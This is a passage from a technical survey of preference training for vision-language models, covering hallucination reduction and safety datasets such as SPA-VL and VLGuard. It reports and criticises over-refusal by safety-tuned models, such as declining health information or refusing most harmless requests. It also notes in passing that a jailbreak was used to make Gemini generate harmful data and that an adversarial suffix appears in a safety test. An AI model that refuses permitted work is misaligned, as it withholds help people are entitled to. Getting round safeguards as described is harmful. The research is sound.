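When the model generates the rejected answers itself, its common mistakes appear in the preference data more often than its rare ones, without anyone having to guess what they are. This is useful because correcting common mistakes improves reliability more. If a model adds an imaginary chair to 30% of kitchen descriptions and an imaginary giraffe to one in 10,000, pairs that penalise the chairs could make it much more reliable, whereas pairs that penalise the giraffes could eliminate them completely without users noticing any difference.

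Training can also nearly stop too early when the chosen answer is very unlike the model's own writing. Suppose the model gives a GPT-4V description a log-probability 100 lower than that of its own description. With β at 0.1, the two become equally likely only at a margin of 10. But the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 at a margin of 5, which is only halfway. Even when the margin grows, the chosen answer may not become any more likely.

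It is plausible that DPO has difficulty in practice teaching a preferred answer whose probability under the reference model is near zero. Yang and colleagues argue that it can never teach such an answer. That claim is too strong, because their argument is exact only at a probability of zero, and a language model normally gives every answer some probability.

Their method, OPA-DPO, tries to solve this much as Rafailov and colleagues did for text, with a round of SFT before DPO. The model answers 4,800 questions, and GPT-4V corrects each answer with as few changes as possible. The SFT uses these corrected answers along with existing good ones, and the result becomes the reference model. To test the extra step, Yang and colleagues also ran the same DPO training without it:

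| LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER | 7B: descriptions with an invented object | 7B: coverage | 13B: descriptions with an invented object | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

Adding SFT roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with DPO alone. In the 7B model, coverage was the same with and without it, so the gain didn't come from saying less. Yang and colleagues also examined 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. DPO alone left their probabilities almost unchanged, as the argument implies.

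The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of on-policy data from the effect of extra training, because the added SFT step is itself useful. In the 7B model, SFT alone removed 11.5 percentage points, DPO alone removed 12.1, and the two together removed 23.1, which is about what one would expect if the steps worked independently. The 13B results are better evidence that SFT helps DPO, since the steps removed 10.4 and 4.3 points separately but 19.0 together. For both models, the experiment concerns the chosen answers, so it doesn't test whether a model learns less from errors that someone else invented.

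Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, test this more directly. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of its own answers and, separately, on pairs written by other models, with the same procedure otherwise. They then averaged five error scores from AMBER and Object HalBench. Training on its own answers reduced the model's average from 25.2 to 3.7. The average was 11.2 with answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 15.6 with GPT-5 mini's and 16.0 with Qwen3-VL-30B's. All three are much stronger than LLaVA, so better writing didn't make up for the mismatch between their answers and LLaVA's own.

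The model's exact wording seems to matter less than its mistakes. When Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in every SENTINEL pair, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%. In *RLHF-V*, training on corrections of Muffin's answers reduced Muffin's overall hallucination rate by about 26% in relative terms, but LLaVA's by only 5.9%. This is weaker evidence that a model's own mistakes matter, because the two models differ in other ways. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* also reports that on-policy data works significantly better, and proposes a trained classifier to label it.

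Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly fit this explanation. The ranges below give the lowest and highest AMBER figures from five papers, some of which reprint one another's numbers. The last method is Nam and Jeong's.

| Method | Source of the rejected answer | Descriptions with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 34.7–36.8% | 51.0–51.8% |
| HA-DPO | The model | 29.9–35.6% | 49.7–52.1% |
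| POVID | Errors inserted into a correct answer | 28.7–34.3% | 51.3% |
| Phrase-level alignment | Altered phrases | 32.2–33.3% | 53.0% |
| RLAIF-V | The model | 15.7–16.2% | 50.4% |
| Hallucination-targeted DPO (Fu and colleagues) | The model under difficult conditions | 15.8% | 50.2% |
| SENTINEL | The model | 13.6–14.6% | – |
| OPA-DPO | The model | 11.6–13.7% | 47.9% |
| Vision-driven synthesis | The model, given a list of objects | 9.6% | – |

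Methods that inserted errors did little to reduce hallucination in descriptions, while most methods that used the model's own errors did much better. HA-DPO is an exception; its results vary widely between papers, and one team found no improvement. Fu and colleagues' method worked well even though many of its chosen answers came from GPT-4V, and HSA-DPO succeeded with corrected answers. These results are harder to reconcile with the strict version of the on-policy argument, which requires the model to write the chosen answers too. Overall, the evidence is stronger for using the model's own mistakes as rejected answers than for requiring it to write the chosen ones.

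### Visual cues and rubrics

Nam and Jeong try to improve the answers a judge can choose from. The model being trained first writes several captions of a photograph, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, turns each caption into a new picture. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the original, lists the objects they share, and combines the lists into one visual cue. Given this cue, the model being trained writes eight descriptions, and the judge picks the best and the worst. During DPO the model sees only the original image and question, so it has to learn to answer without the cue.

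The simpler part of the procedure produced most of the benefit. Without the cue, the average error score still fell from 25.2 to 7.1, about 84% of the full improvement. The choice of judge made little difference. Qwen3-VL-30B agreed with the larger judge on 98.4% of the selections, and GPT-5 mini on 95.8%.

Detecting objects isn't enough for charts, diagrams and reasoning. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) have strong models write a checklist, or rubric, for each question. Essential items cover what a correct answer must contain, and additional items cover useful details and intermediate steps. The model being trained writes 32 answers, and a judge model gives each item no credit, half credit or full credit. The judge grades each answer three times, and the median is used.

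A chosen answer must get full credit on every essential item, except that it may get half credit on one. A rejected answer must fail at least one essential item or get half credit on at least two. The two answers' weighted total scores must also differ by a minimum amount, so near-ties don't become pairs.

Yu, Hong and colleagues compared two ways of choosing DPO pairs for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The original model averaged 81.1 on three benchmarks of diagrams, charts and reasoning. DPO lowered the average to 75.8 when pairs were chosen by the outcome of each answer, and raised it to 82.7 when they were chosen with rubrics. The model had written its own answers in both cases, so on-policy data can make a model worse if the selection is crude. This may be because the model can misread a chart and still reach the right result, and selection by outcome would reward the misreading too. On a broader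 in-house benchmark, rubrics raised the average from 59.5 to 61.0. None of these benchmarks measures hallucination directly, so the results show better visual question answering but only suggest that rubrics would reduce invented content.

### Smaller gains on newer models

The dramatic reductions come mainly from LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023 and hallucinates a great deal. Nam and Jeong applied their method to four newer models as well:

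| Model | Average error score before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.2 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.5 | 8.7 | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 6.8 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 8.2 | 14% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12% |

The newer models all improved, and their average scores on three general benchmarks rose by about 1 point. But the method removed only 12% to 24% of their measured errors, compared with 85% in an old model. The newer models start with fewer errors, and the remaining errors may be harder to fix. Some developers, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory with InternVL3.5, have already used preference training.

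Other results beyond LLaVA-1.5 are mixed. Phrase-level alignment reduced the share of VILA-1.5-13B's AMBER descriptions with an invented object only slightly, from 56.1% to 54.2%. OPA-DPO cut this share from 73.3% to 25.0% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a 2024 model, but coverage also fell from 72.9% to 61.2%. A developer would need the length-matched comparison described earlier to know how much of that improvement is real. The gains reported here for VLFeedback, RLHF-V, RLAIF-V, POVID, HA-DPO, SENTINEL and Fu and colleagues' method all come from LLaVA-1.5 or models of about the same age. None of these papers reports hallucination results for a model released in 2026.

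### Choosing a method by budget

SENTINEL's procedure is the best starting point for a team with little computing power and no annotation budget. It needs only the model, two free detectors and several thousand images. It won't help with wrong numbers, misread text or most position errors, because the detectors check only whether objects are present. VLFeedback takes less work because the pairs already exist, but the answers come from other, older models.

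A team that can run a larger open model as a judge should have its own model write about eight answers per image and keep the ones the judge rates best and worst. This covers more kinds of error than a detector does, and Nam and Jeong's results suggest that a 30-billion-parameter judge is large enough. Generating extra pictures for visual cues can wait until the simpler version works. Rubrics are worth considering for charts and reasoning, but scoring 32 answers three times each takes 96 judgements per question, in addition to the work of writing the rubrics.

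Money for human annotators is best spent on correcting the model's own answers, particularly where a mistake could hurt someone. People can catch errors that an object detector would miss, such as a model misreading 100mg as 200mg. About 1,000 corrected answers may be enough for a useful first experiment, given that *RLHF-V* used 1,400. If the corrected answers are very different from the model's usual writing, a short round of SFT on them before DPO is a sensible precaution.

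It helps to read a few hundred of the model's answers before choosing which preference pairs to build, whatever the budget. If most of the errors are misread labels, thousands of pairs about objects that aren't in the image will help very little.

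## Building preference pairs against harmful output

Developers have to decide what a model should refuse before they make any preference pairs. This is a policy choice, unlike deciding which of two descriptions correctly says whether a photograph contains a chair, which anyone can check against the photograph. The published datasets follow different policies, and a model trained on one of them learns its makers' choices.

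### Deciding what to refuse, and how

The first decision is which harms to cover. Zong and colleagues gave VLGuard four main categories: privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. SPA-VL has 53 narrow ones in six domains. A longer list covers more dangers, but also more material that people have good reasons to ask about. The BeaverTails-V dataset, introduced in *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has 20 categories, one of which includes ghosts and dark settings. A developer whose users want to talk about horror films should probably drop that category. Developers need to take similar care with privacy if some users are blind and want their mail read aloud.

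Next, the developer has to say what a good answer looks like. It could be a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, or safe help. Ji and colleagues score safety from −3 to 3, and a bare refusal gets only 0 or 1. Answers that warn the user and take some responsibility for advising them get 2 or 3. These invented examples show why one kind of answer doesn't suit every request:

| Image and request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
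|---|---|---|
| A bomb; how do I make this? | Declines and says why | Gives instructions |
| Bleach and an ammonia cleaner; can I mix these? | Warns of poisonous fumes and suggests using one alone | Declines without a warning |
| An envelope; who is this from? | Reads out the name | Declines, citing privacy |

If every pair were like the one about the bomb, the model could satisfy the training objective just by refusing more. The other two pairs penalise refusals that are unhelpful or dangerous.

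The third decision is how many harmless requests to include. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (2024), an early survey, lists this as an open question, along with whether to mix safety examples with ordinary ones or train on them separately. VLGuard and SPA-VL both include a large share of harmless requests, though they do so in different ways.

### SPA-VL step by step

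Zhang and colleagues automated almost all of the work on SPA-VL:

1. **Images.** They searched LAION-5B, a huge public collection, with six keywords for each of the 53 categories. They dropped images containing more than five words and removed explicit ones by hand.
2. **Requests.** Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision wrote an easy question about each image that might draw out a harmful answer. Gemini 1.0 Pro then turned it into a harder question and a statement. Because Gemini avoids writing harmful text, the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that talks a model out of its safety rules.
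3. **Answers.** Ten open models answered, as did Gemini with and without a jailbreak. MD-Judge, a safety classifier, rated 4% of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers unsafe, compared with 49% of the jailbroken Gemini's.
4. **Pairing.** The researchers sorted the 12 models into five groups by how often their answers were unsafe. For each request, they drew two answers at random from different groups.
5. **Judging.** GPT-4V chose the less harmful answer or, if the two were equally harmless, the more helpful one. It judged each pair twice with the order swapped, since a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers kept a pair only if both verdicts agreed.

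When GPT-4V refused to judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision made the choice. The training set has 93,258 pairs, and the rest of the dataset is for validation and testing. People checked 530 pairs for each of the three kinds of request and agreed with GPT-4V on 94% to 98% of them.

### What DPO on SPA-VL achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on samples of different sizes. The table gives the share of requests that the model answered unsafely. HarmEval, SPA-VL's own test, has five questions for each of the 53 categories. The version of AdvBench used here adds a suffix with an instruction to begin with an enthusiastic yes.

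| Pairs used for DPO | HarmEval | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.15% | 20.54% | 99.81% |
| 100 | 43.40% | 19.94% | 99.62% |
| 1,000 | 26.04% | 18.75% | 96.73% |
| 5,000 | 1.89% | 4.46% | 40.00% |
| 10,000 | 0.38% | 2.53% | 6.54% |
| 30,000 | 0.00% | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| About 90,000 | 0.75% | 1.49% | 0.00% |

HarmEval, the test most like the training data, improved first. After 1,000 pairs, the HarmEval rate had fallen by 18 percentage points and the MM-SafetyBench rate by less than 2. With 5,000 pairs, the model still complied with 40% of the requests with the suffix, although safety tuning would have looked nearly complete on HarmEval alone. The slight rise at 90,000 pairs may well be chance, since on HarmEval it amounts to only two answers.

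PPO also started more slowly on the other two tests, as it had on MM-SafetyBench. With 5,000 pairs, the PPO model still gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of HarmEval's questions and 85.8% of the requests with the suffix. By 30,000 pairs it had almost caught up, although its rate of unsafe answers to the suffix requests never quite reached zero.

DPO on SPA-VL also reduced harmful output from other models. On MM-SafetyBench, the rate of harmful output fell from 16.2% to 1.0% for InternLM-XComposer-7B and from 14.3% to 1.6% for Qwen-VL-Chat. There is also some sign that the effect transfers to images unlike those in the training data. SPA-VL's images contain almost no text, but LLaVA's rate on requests printed as an image fell from 22.6% to 0.6%.

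The starting figures need more caution than the final ones. MM-SafetyBench's developers reported an attack success rate of 72.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with their combined images, while Zhang and colleagues report 17.3% for the same model and image format. Zhang and colleagues' judge is given only the answer, and its instructions don't mention missing disclaimers, which count as failures in several scenarios of the original test. On AdvBench without the suffix, Zhang and colleagues found that the untuned model answered 98.1% of harmful requests, whereas Zong and colleagues found 6.5%, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed greatly. DPO clearly made the model much safer under Zhang and colleagues' conditions, but the fall from 98% to zero is a poor estimate of DPO's effect on a model running with its usual prompt.

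### Why bad answers are useful

Zhang and colleagues also varied which models supplied the answers, with about 10,000 pairs each time:

| Source of the answers | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench | AdvBench with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three safest models | 9.7% | 32.5% | 65.4% |
| Five fairly safe models | 6.6% | 14.8% | 35.0% |
| Five least safe models | 6.7% | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| All 12 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 6.5% |

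Preference pairs built from the three safest models' answers gave the worst results on all three tests. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model needs unsafe answers to learn what to avoid and safe ones to learn what to do instead. This fits how DPO works, because a pair of polite refusals can teach the model only which refusal is better.

Including the trained model's own answers may also explain part of the result. LLaVA-1.5, the model being trained, is one of the five fairly safe models and one of the 12, but it isn't in either of the other groups. The two sets that gave the best results against the suffix were therefore also the only ones that contained its answers, and a model's own answers seem to matter a good deal for hallucination. Variety probably matters more here, since LLaVA supplied a smaller share of the answers in the set of 12 and that set did best. A run with the other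 11 models would help to separate the two effects.

Varying the requests also helped. With the same number of pairs, a model trained only on easy questions complied with 24.0% of the suffix requests, compared with 6.5% for a model trained on the full mix. A model trained only on statements complied with slightly fewer (5.0%), but 8.7% of its HarmEval answers were unsafe, compared with 0.4% for the full mix.

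### What SPA-VL's pairs teach

MD-Judge rated 11.7% of the chosen answers in the training set unsafe, and 42.2% of the rejected ones. If those ratings are right, DPO favoured an unsafe answer in about 11,000 pairs. GPT-4V's choices matched people's very often, so in most of these pairs both answers were probably bad and GPT-4V picked the milder one. That ranking is sensible, but a developer shouldn't want to make even the milder set of instructions for fraud more likely. Dropping every pair whose chosen answer MD-Judge rates unsafe would do little harm, since tens of thousands would remain.

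The same two percentages imply that only 31% to 42% of the pairs have a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Most of the others compare two safe answers or two unsafe ones. These can still be useful, because MD-Judge rated only about half the requests unsafe, and on a harmless request the more helpful answer should be preferred. But calling the dataset "90,000 safety pairs" overstates how many train the model to avoid harm.

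Chosen answers were also about a fifth longer than rejected ones, so the model could learn to write longer answers. The two were almost equal in length for security threats, where 64% of requests were unsafe, but chosen answers were 40% longer for trade and compliance, where 29% of requests were unsafe. Much of the extra length therefore seems to come from fuller answers to mild questions. This is better than padding, but answer length is still worth checking after training.

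The HarmEval result is not fully independent of the training process. MD-Judge helped sort the answers for pairing and later scored the trained model, and Zhang and colleagues wrote HarmEval's questions for the same 53 categories as the training data. GPT-4V chose the winning answers, so the model wasn't trained directly on MD-Judge's verdicts, but any kind of harm that MD-Judge tends to miss could go undetected in both sorting and scoring. The results on MM-SafetyBench and AdvBench are better evidence because other teams wrote those requests.

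Ji and colleagues argue that the text in SPA-VL is often harmful by itself, and their annotators judged more than half of the images in some categories to be safe. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 4.0% of SPA-VL's requests unsafely without the images and 10.8% with them. For their own dataset, BeaverTails-V, the rate rose from 3.6% to 27.6%. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, the images raised the rate by similar amounts in both datasets (19 and 22 percentage points), so support for the criticism depends on the model tested. If the criticism holds, a model trained on SPA-VL could learn to refuse largely from the wording.

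An example in the paper's appendix shows how much depends on the definition of harm. The user presents a picture about drug addiction and asks which illegal drugs are most likely to cause lasting physical and psychological damage. The original LLaVA names heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine and mentions overdose and organ damage. The DPO model declines to give any information about illicit substances. The PPO model doesn't name the drugs either, but suggests counselling and support groups. Zhang and colleagues present the DPO model's refusal as a reduction in harm, but the original answer gives information that a health leaflet might give.

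### VLGuard, which has no pairs

VLGuard is a much smaller dataset for SFT, and each request in it comes with one good answer. Zong and colleagues used two kinds of unsafe example:

- **A harmful image with one request.** The request may be harmless in itself, and the answer explains what is wrong with the image. There are 977 of these, with images from existing collections of hateful memes, dangerous objects, misleading adverts and private photographs.
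- **A harmless image with a harmful request.** There are 1,023 of these. Each image also appears with a safe request and a normal answer, so the model can't decide whether to refuse from the picture alone.

That makes about 2,000 unsafe examples and 1,000 safe ones. Zong and colleagues tried both tuning a finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples and mixing VLGuard into the model's original fine-tuning data, where it made up about 0.3% of the total. The two methods worked about equally well on VLGuard's own test. On AdvBench with the suffix, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate fell from 78.3% to 13.1% with separate tuning and 10.6% with mixing. For this model at least, it doesn't seem to matter much when the safety examples are added.

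The share of harmful requests answered didn't fall as close to zero for MiniGPT-v2, another early open model, as it did for LLaVA. Before tuning, MiniGPT-v2 answered 87% to 88% of the requests in the two unsafe parts of VLGuard's test. After separate tuning, it still answered 5.2% of the harmful requests about harmless images and 12.4% of the requests about harmful images.

Zong and colleagues also varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000. A small number was enough to stop most answers to plainly harmful text requests, and adding more mainly helped against the suffix. Three people compared answers from before and after tuning without knowing which was which. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they preferred the tuned model's answer 93% to 97% of the time on unsafe requests, and 50% to 55% of the time on safe ones. Thirty requests of each type are enough to confirm the large change on unsafe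 requests, but too few to rule out a small loss of quality on safe ones.

The examples with harmful images risk teaching the model to object to a picture even when the user's question about it is reasonable. VLGuard's kind of answer would satisfy a teacher who asks what makes a meme hateful, but not a content moderator who needs its text transcribed.

### Labelling safety and helpfulness separately

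A single preference label has to combine helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. Bomb-making instructions are more helpful than a refusal, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, but much less safe. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) labelled the two separately for text in *BeaverTails*, and Ji, Chen and colleagues did the same for images in BeaverTails-V. Each of the roughly 30,000 pairs in BeaverTails-V has labels for which answer is safer and which is more helpful, as well as ratings of how severe the harm is. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (October 2026) trains on BeaverTails-V and uses MM-SafetyBench as an independent test.

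Safe RLHF-V is Ji and colleagues' way of training on both labels. It uses PPO, not DPO. A reward model *R* learns from the helpfulness labels and a cost model *C* from the safety labels, and training aims for

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0$$

In practice, the software maximises the average reward minus λ times the average cost. Suppose that answering a risky request would add 2 to the reward and 1 to the cost. Answering would then raise the total if λ were 1 and lower it if λ were 3. The software raises λ while the model's answers are too harmful and lowers it once they are safe enough. Ji and colleagues had to cap λ because training could otherwise collapse. When they fixed λ instead, the results depended heavily on the value they chose, and some models produced gibberish.

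They compared this with DPO on one set of labels at a time. GPT-4o judged which answer was safer, the trained model's or the original LLaVA-1.5-7B's. These are the trained model's win rates, so 50% means no change:

| Training | BeaverTails-V | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 23.5% | 52.9% | 49.1% | 44.1% |
| DPO on safety labels | 79.3% | 76.6% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
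| Safe RLHF-V | 57.9% | 72.0% | 62.0% | 61.1% |

DPO on helpfulness labels for harmful requests can make a model less safe than it was before any training, as it did on BeaverTails-V. DPO on the dataset's safety labels improved safety more than Safe RLHF-V did on every test in the table.

The argument for Safe RLHF-V is that it also made answers more helpful. In an experiment with LLaVA-1.6-7B, its helpfulness win rate was 77.0% on BeaverTails-V and 70.4% on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 43.1% on MM-SafetyBench for DPO on the safety labels. But the judge was told to ignore safety when rating helpfulness, and most of the requests in these tests are harmful, so it is not obvious that a developer should want a high score. Helpfulness on ordinary requests would be a better measure.

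The cost model also needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model picked the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time, while the cost model picked the safer one only 54.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With 15,000 pairs, the cost model reached 79.3%. This may help explain why PPO performs worse than DPO when there are few safety pairs.

Developers can use separate labels for safety and helpfulness with ordinary DPO. If only one answer in a pair is safe, it should be the chosen answer. If both are safe, the more helpful one should be chosen, and if both are unsafe, the pair should be discarded. This is close to SPA-VL's rule for judging, but it would remove the pairs in which the chosen answer is harmful.

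### Paying people to label

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used human annotators instead of an AI judge. More than 50 of them worked for two months, scoring answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranking them. A question with a long answer took over eight minutes on average. If every answer was bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if every answer was good, they added errors to create a bad one. This produced over 120,000 pairs from about 30,000 questions. Only 1,999 of the questions, or 7%, concerned safety.

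Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained three models on the whole set with a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner. They report that unsafe behaviour fell by at least half, but their own averages show this for only one of the three:

| Model | Unsafe behaviour before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 40.2% | 13.9% | 65% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.4% | 47.1% | 28% |
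| InternVL2-1B | 46.6% | 38.9% | 17% |

The smallest model got worse at resisting harmful requests written in images, with its failure rate rising from 26.3% to 35.2%. Small models may have more difficulty learning when to refuse. The training answers may also have been too unlike the model's own, since much larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them.

Human labels are easier to justify for hallucination than for harm. People notice small visual errors that AI judges miss, whereas GPT-4V agreed with people on almost all of SPA-VL's safety comparisons. A team with some annotation budget would do better to spend it on borderline requests, where the policy is unclear, than on thousands of obvious ones.

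### DREAM: fine-tuning, then pairs of the model's own answers

*DREAM* (Liu, Guo et al., 2025) combines SFT with DPO. A teacher model first lists the risks in a request, looking separately at the instruction, any other text the user supplies, the image and any writing inside the image. It then writes an answer that explains the risks and gives whatever help is safe. The student model learns to imitate these answers through SFT, without seeing the list of risks.

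For DPO, the student writes several answers to each request. The teacher gives each answer up to 10 points for covering the listed risks and up to 10 for being safe and useful overall. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. After a round of training, the student writes new answers and the process repeats, so the pairs reflect its current mistakes.

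Liu, Guo and colleagues tested each stage on SIUO, whose images and requests are harmless separately but dangerous together. They used VLGuard's requests for training:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on SIUO | Safe | Useful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.2% | 82.6% | 10.2% |
| After SFT | 33.4% | 70.7% | 24.0% |
| After SFT and DPO | 38.3% | 79.0% | 28.7% |

SFT produced about three quarters of the improvement in answers that were both safe and useful. DPO improved safety less than SFT did, but it recovered most of the usefulness lost during SFT. The percentages are consistent with a test of 167 questions, so DPO's contribution to the last column is only eight answers. Its gain in usefulness, about 14 answers, is a little more convincing.

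When Liu, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on VLGuard's own answers instead, 22.2% of its answers on SIUO were both safe and useful. It also needlessly refused 82% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, compared with 16% for DREAM. With InternVL2-26B, VLGuard tuning gave more safe answers than DREAM (63.5% against 44.3%) but fewer that were both safe and useful (33.5% against 39.5%). These comparisons are fair only if the VLGuard runs also included enough ordinary examples, which Zong and colleagues had found necessary.

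The researchers also ran DREAM on 30,000 of SPA-VL's requests. The resulting model gave safe and useful answers to 38.3% of SIUO, compared with 24.6% for DPO and 31.7% for PPO with the same amount of SPA-VL data. Because the requests all came from the same source, DREAM's better answers and added SFT stage must account for most of the difference. Liu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DREAM's answers tend to be wordy.

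### Choosing between pairs and plain fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a better starting point than DPO. A few thousand examples are enough to stop most answers to plainly harmful requests, and none of the examples has to contain a harmful answer. MD-Judge classifies about 39,000 of the rejected answers in SPA-VL's preference training set as unsafe, and anyone who downloads the set can read them or train on them.

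Preference pairs are most useful for teaching the model when to refuse. SFT can show a good answer to a harmless question that sounds dangerous, but it can't directly penalise a needless refusal, as DPO can when the refusal is the rejected answer. The DREAM results are consistent with this, since usefulness recovered during the DPO stage. In Lou and colleagues' test of everyday dangers, SPA-VL's pairs improved all three models, while VLGuard tuning made two of them worse. But SPA-VL is about 30 times the size of VLGuard and far more varied, so its advantage may have nothing to do with DPO. Running SFT on SPA-VL's chosen answers alone would be a simple way to test this.

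For most teams, a sensible plan is to fine-tune on a VLGuard-sized set mixed with at least as many ordinary examples, then collect the requests the model still gets wrong, including harmful ones it answers and harmless ones it refuses. The pairs for DPO can come from the model's own answers, as with hallucination, but for safety the judge needs a written policy. Salesforce reversed this order with xGen-MM, running DPO on general preference pairs first and then SFT on VLGuard. With that order, no later stage corrects any needless refusals that the safety examples cause.

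## How the training goes wrong and how it is repaired

A DPO run can produce a worse model even when its logs look normal, because the margin between preferred and rejected answers can grow without the model using the image, or while the preferred answers become less likely. Most proposed repairs add a term to the loss or change the weight of each pair. They usually outperform plain DPO in their developers' own tests, but in some cases the benefit nearly disappears with a newer model or better preference data.

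### Learning the preference without the image

Wang and colleagues, who developed the mDPO method, exposed this fault in an experiment with Bunny-3B, a small multimodal model. They trained it on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

If the chosen answers are usually more careful or more detailed than the rejected ones, the model can widen the margin between them by learning to write that way, regardless of the image. The images contributed nothing that the experiment's 96-question test could detect. This doesn't prove that a model trained with images ignores them, since two models can reach the same score in different ways.

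mDPO adds a term in which the question and the answer stay the same and only the image changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m, q, y_w) - \hat r(m', q, y_w)\big)$$

Here *m* is the original image, *m′* a damaged copy, *q* the question and *y_w* the chosen answer. If the answer's implicit reward is 0.2 with either image, the difference is zero and the term stays at 0.693. The term falls only if training makes the reward higher with the original image than with the damaged one. mDPO also has an anchor term, which helps keep the chosen answer's probability from falling.

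The table shows hallucination rates on three tests, along with coverage on AMBER:

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench | AMBER descriptions with an invented object | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, untuned | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untuned | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
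| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Plain DPO made LLaVA worse on MMHal-Bench, but only by about eight answers, and it did no such harm on the other tests. Its main weakness in these tests was that it helped so little. mDPO did better than plain DPO on all three hallucination tests with both models.

Some of Bunny's improvement may come from describing less, because its coverage fell by 8 points and the paper doesn't compare descriptions of equal length. This is less of a concern for LLaVA, because its coverage ended slightly above the original model's and the share of descriptions with an invented object still fell by 10 points.

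The image term mattered more than the anchor. Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.3% without the image term and 34.3% without the anchor. The choice of damaged image also mattered. A random crop of less than 20% of the original gave the best result, while an unrelated picture gave a rate of 40.7%, probably because the model could too easily tell it apart from the original.

Bunny's overall MMHal-Bench score was higher with mDPO than with plain DPO. About half of the gain came from questions that assume something false about the picture, where its score rose from 1.50 to 4.17 out of 6. On questions about attributes such as colour, Bunny scored lower after mDPO (3.08) than before any preference training (3.92).

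### Making the contrast between images more precise

A random crop is chosen without regard to which part of the picture the question is about. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, use the model's attention to find that part, having noticed that attention often falls in the right place even when the answer is wrong. Enlarging that area raised LLaVA-1.5's TextVQA score from 49.3 to 58.1 without any training.

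A method called OPPO makes two extra versions of each image, one with the relevant area enlarged and one with noise added, then trains the model to favour the good answer more strongly as the evidence gets clearer. It reduced LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 11.3% to 4.3%. The rate was 9.0% without the part of the loss that trains this stronger preference, and 7.5% when the wrong areas were deliberately enlarged. Finding the right area therefore helps, although about half of the improvement didn't depend on it.

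Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, reached a similar diagnosis. They selected TextVQA questions on which attention was already well focused on the answer's location. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 66.3% of these correctly. Plain DPO on human-labelled pairs lowered its score to 65.7%, although its attention became slightly more focused, while P2-DPO raised the score to 70.1%.

P2-DPO has the model answer once with a close-up of the relevant area and once with that area erased, and uses the two answers as a preference pair. A similar step with noisy images produces more pairs, and an extra loss term ties the preferred answer to the clearer image. Since both the data and the loss change, the comparison with plain DPO can't separate their effects. Removing only the extra term raised the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object from 29.3% to 33.1%. But the paper's main results give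 26.7% rather than 29.3% for the complete method, so much of the increase could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Ignoring a helpful description

A model can also fail to use text that accompanies the image. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models on SENTINEL's preference pairs, whose input can include a correct description of the image. They calculated each pair's margin with and without the description. After standard preference training, the two margins were almost equal, so the description hardly affected the model's preference between the answers. Models for which the description made a bigger difference hallucinated less.

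Their repair, C²-DPO, adds a term that falls as the margin with the description pulls ahead of the margin without it:

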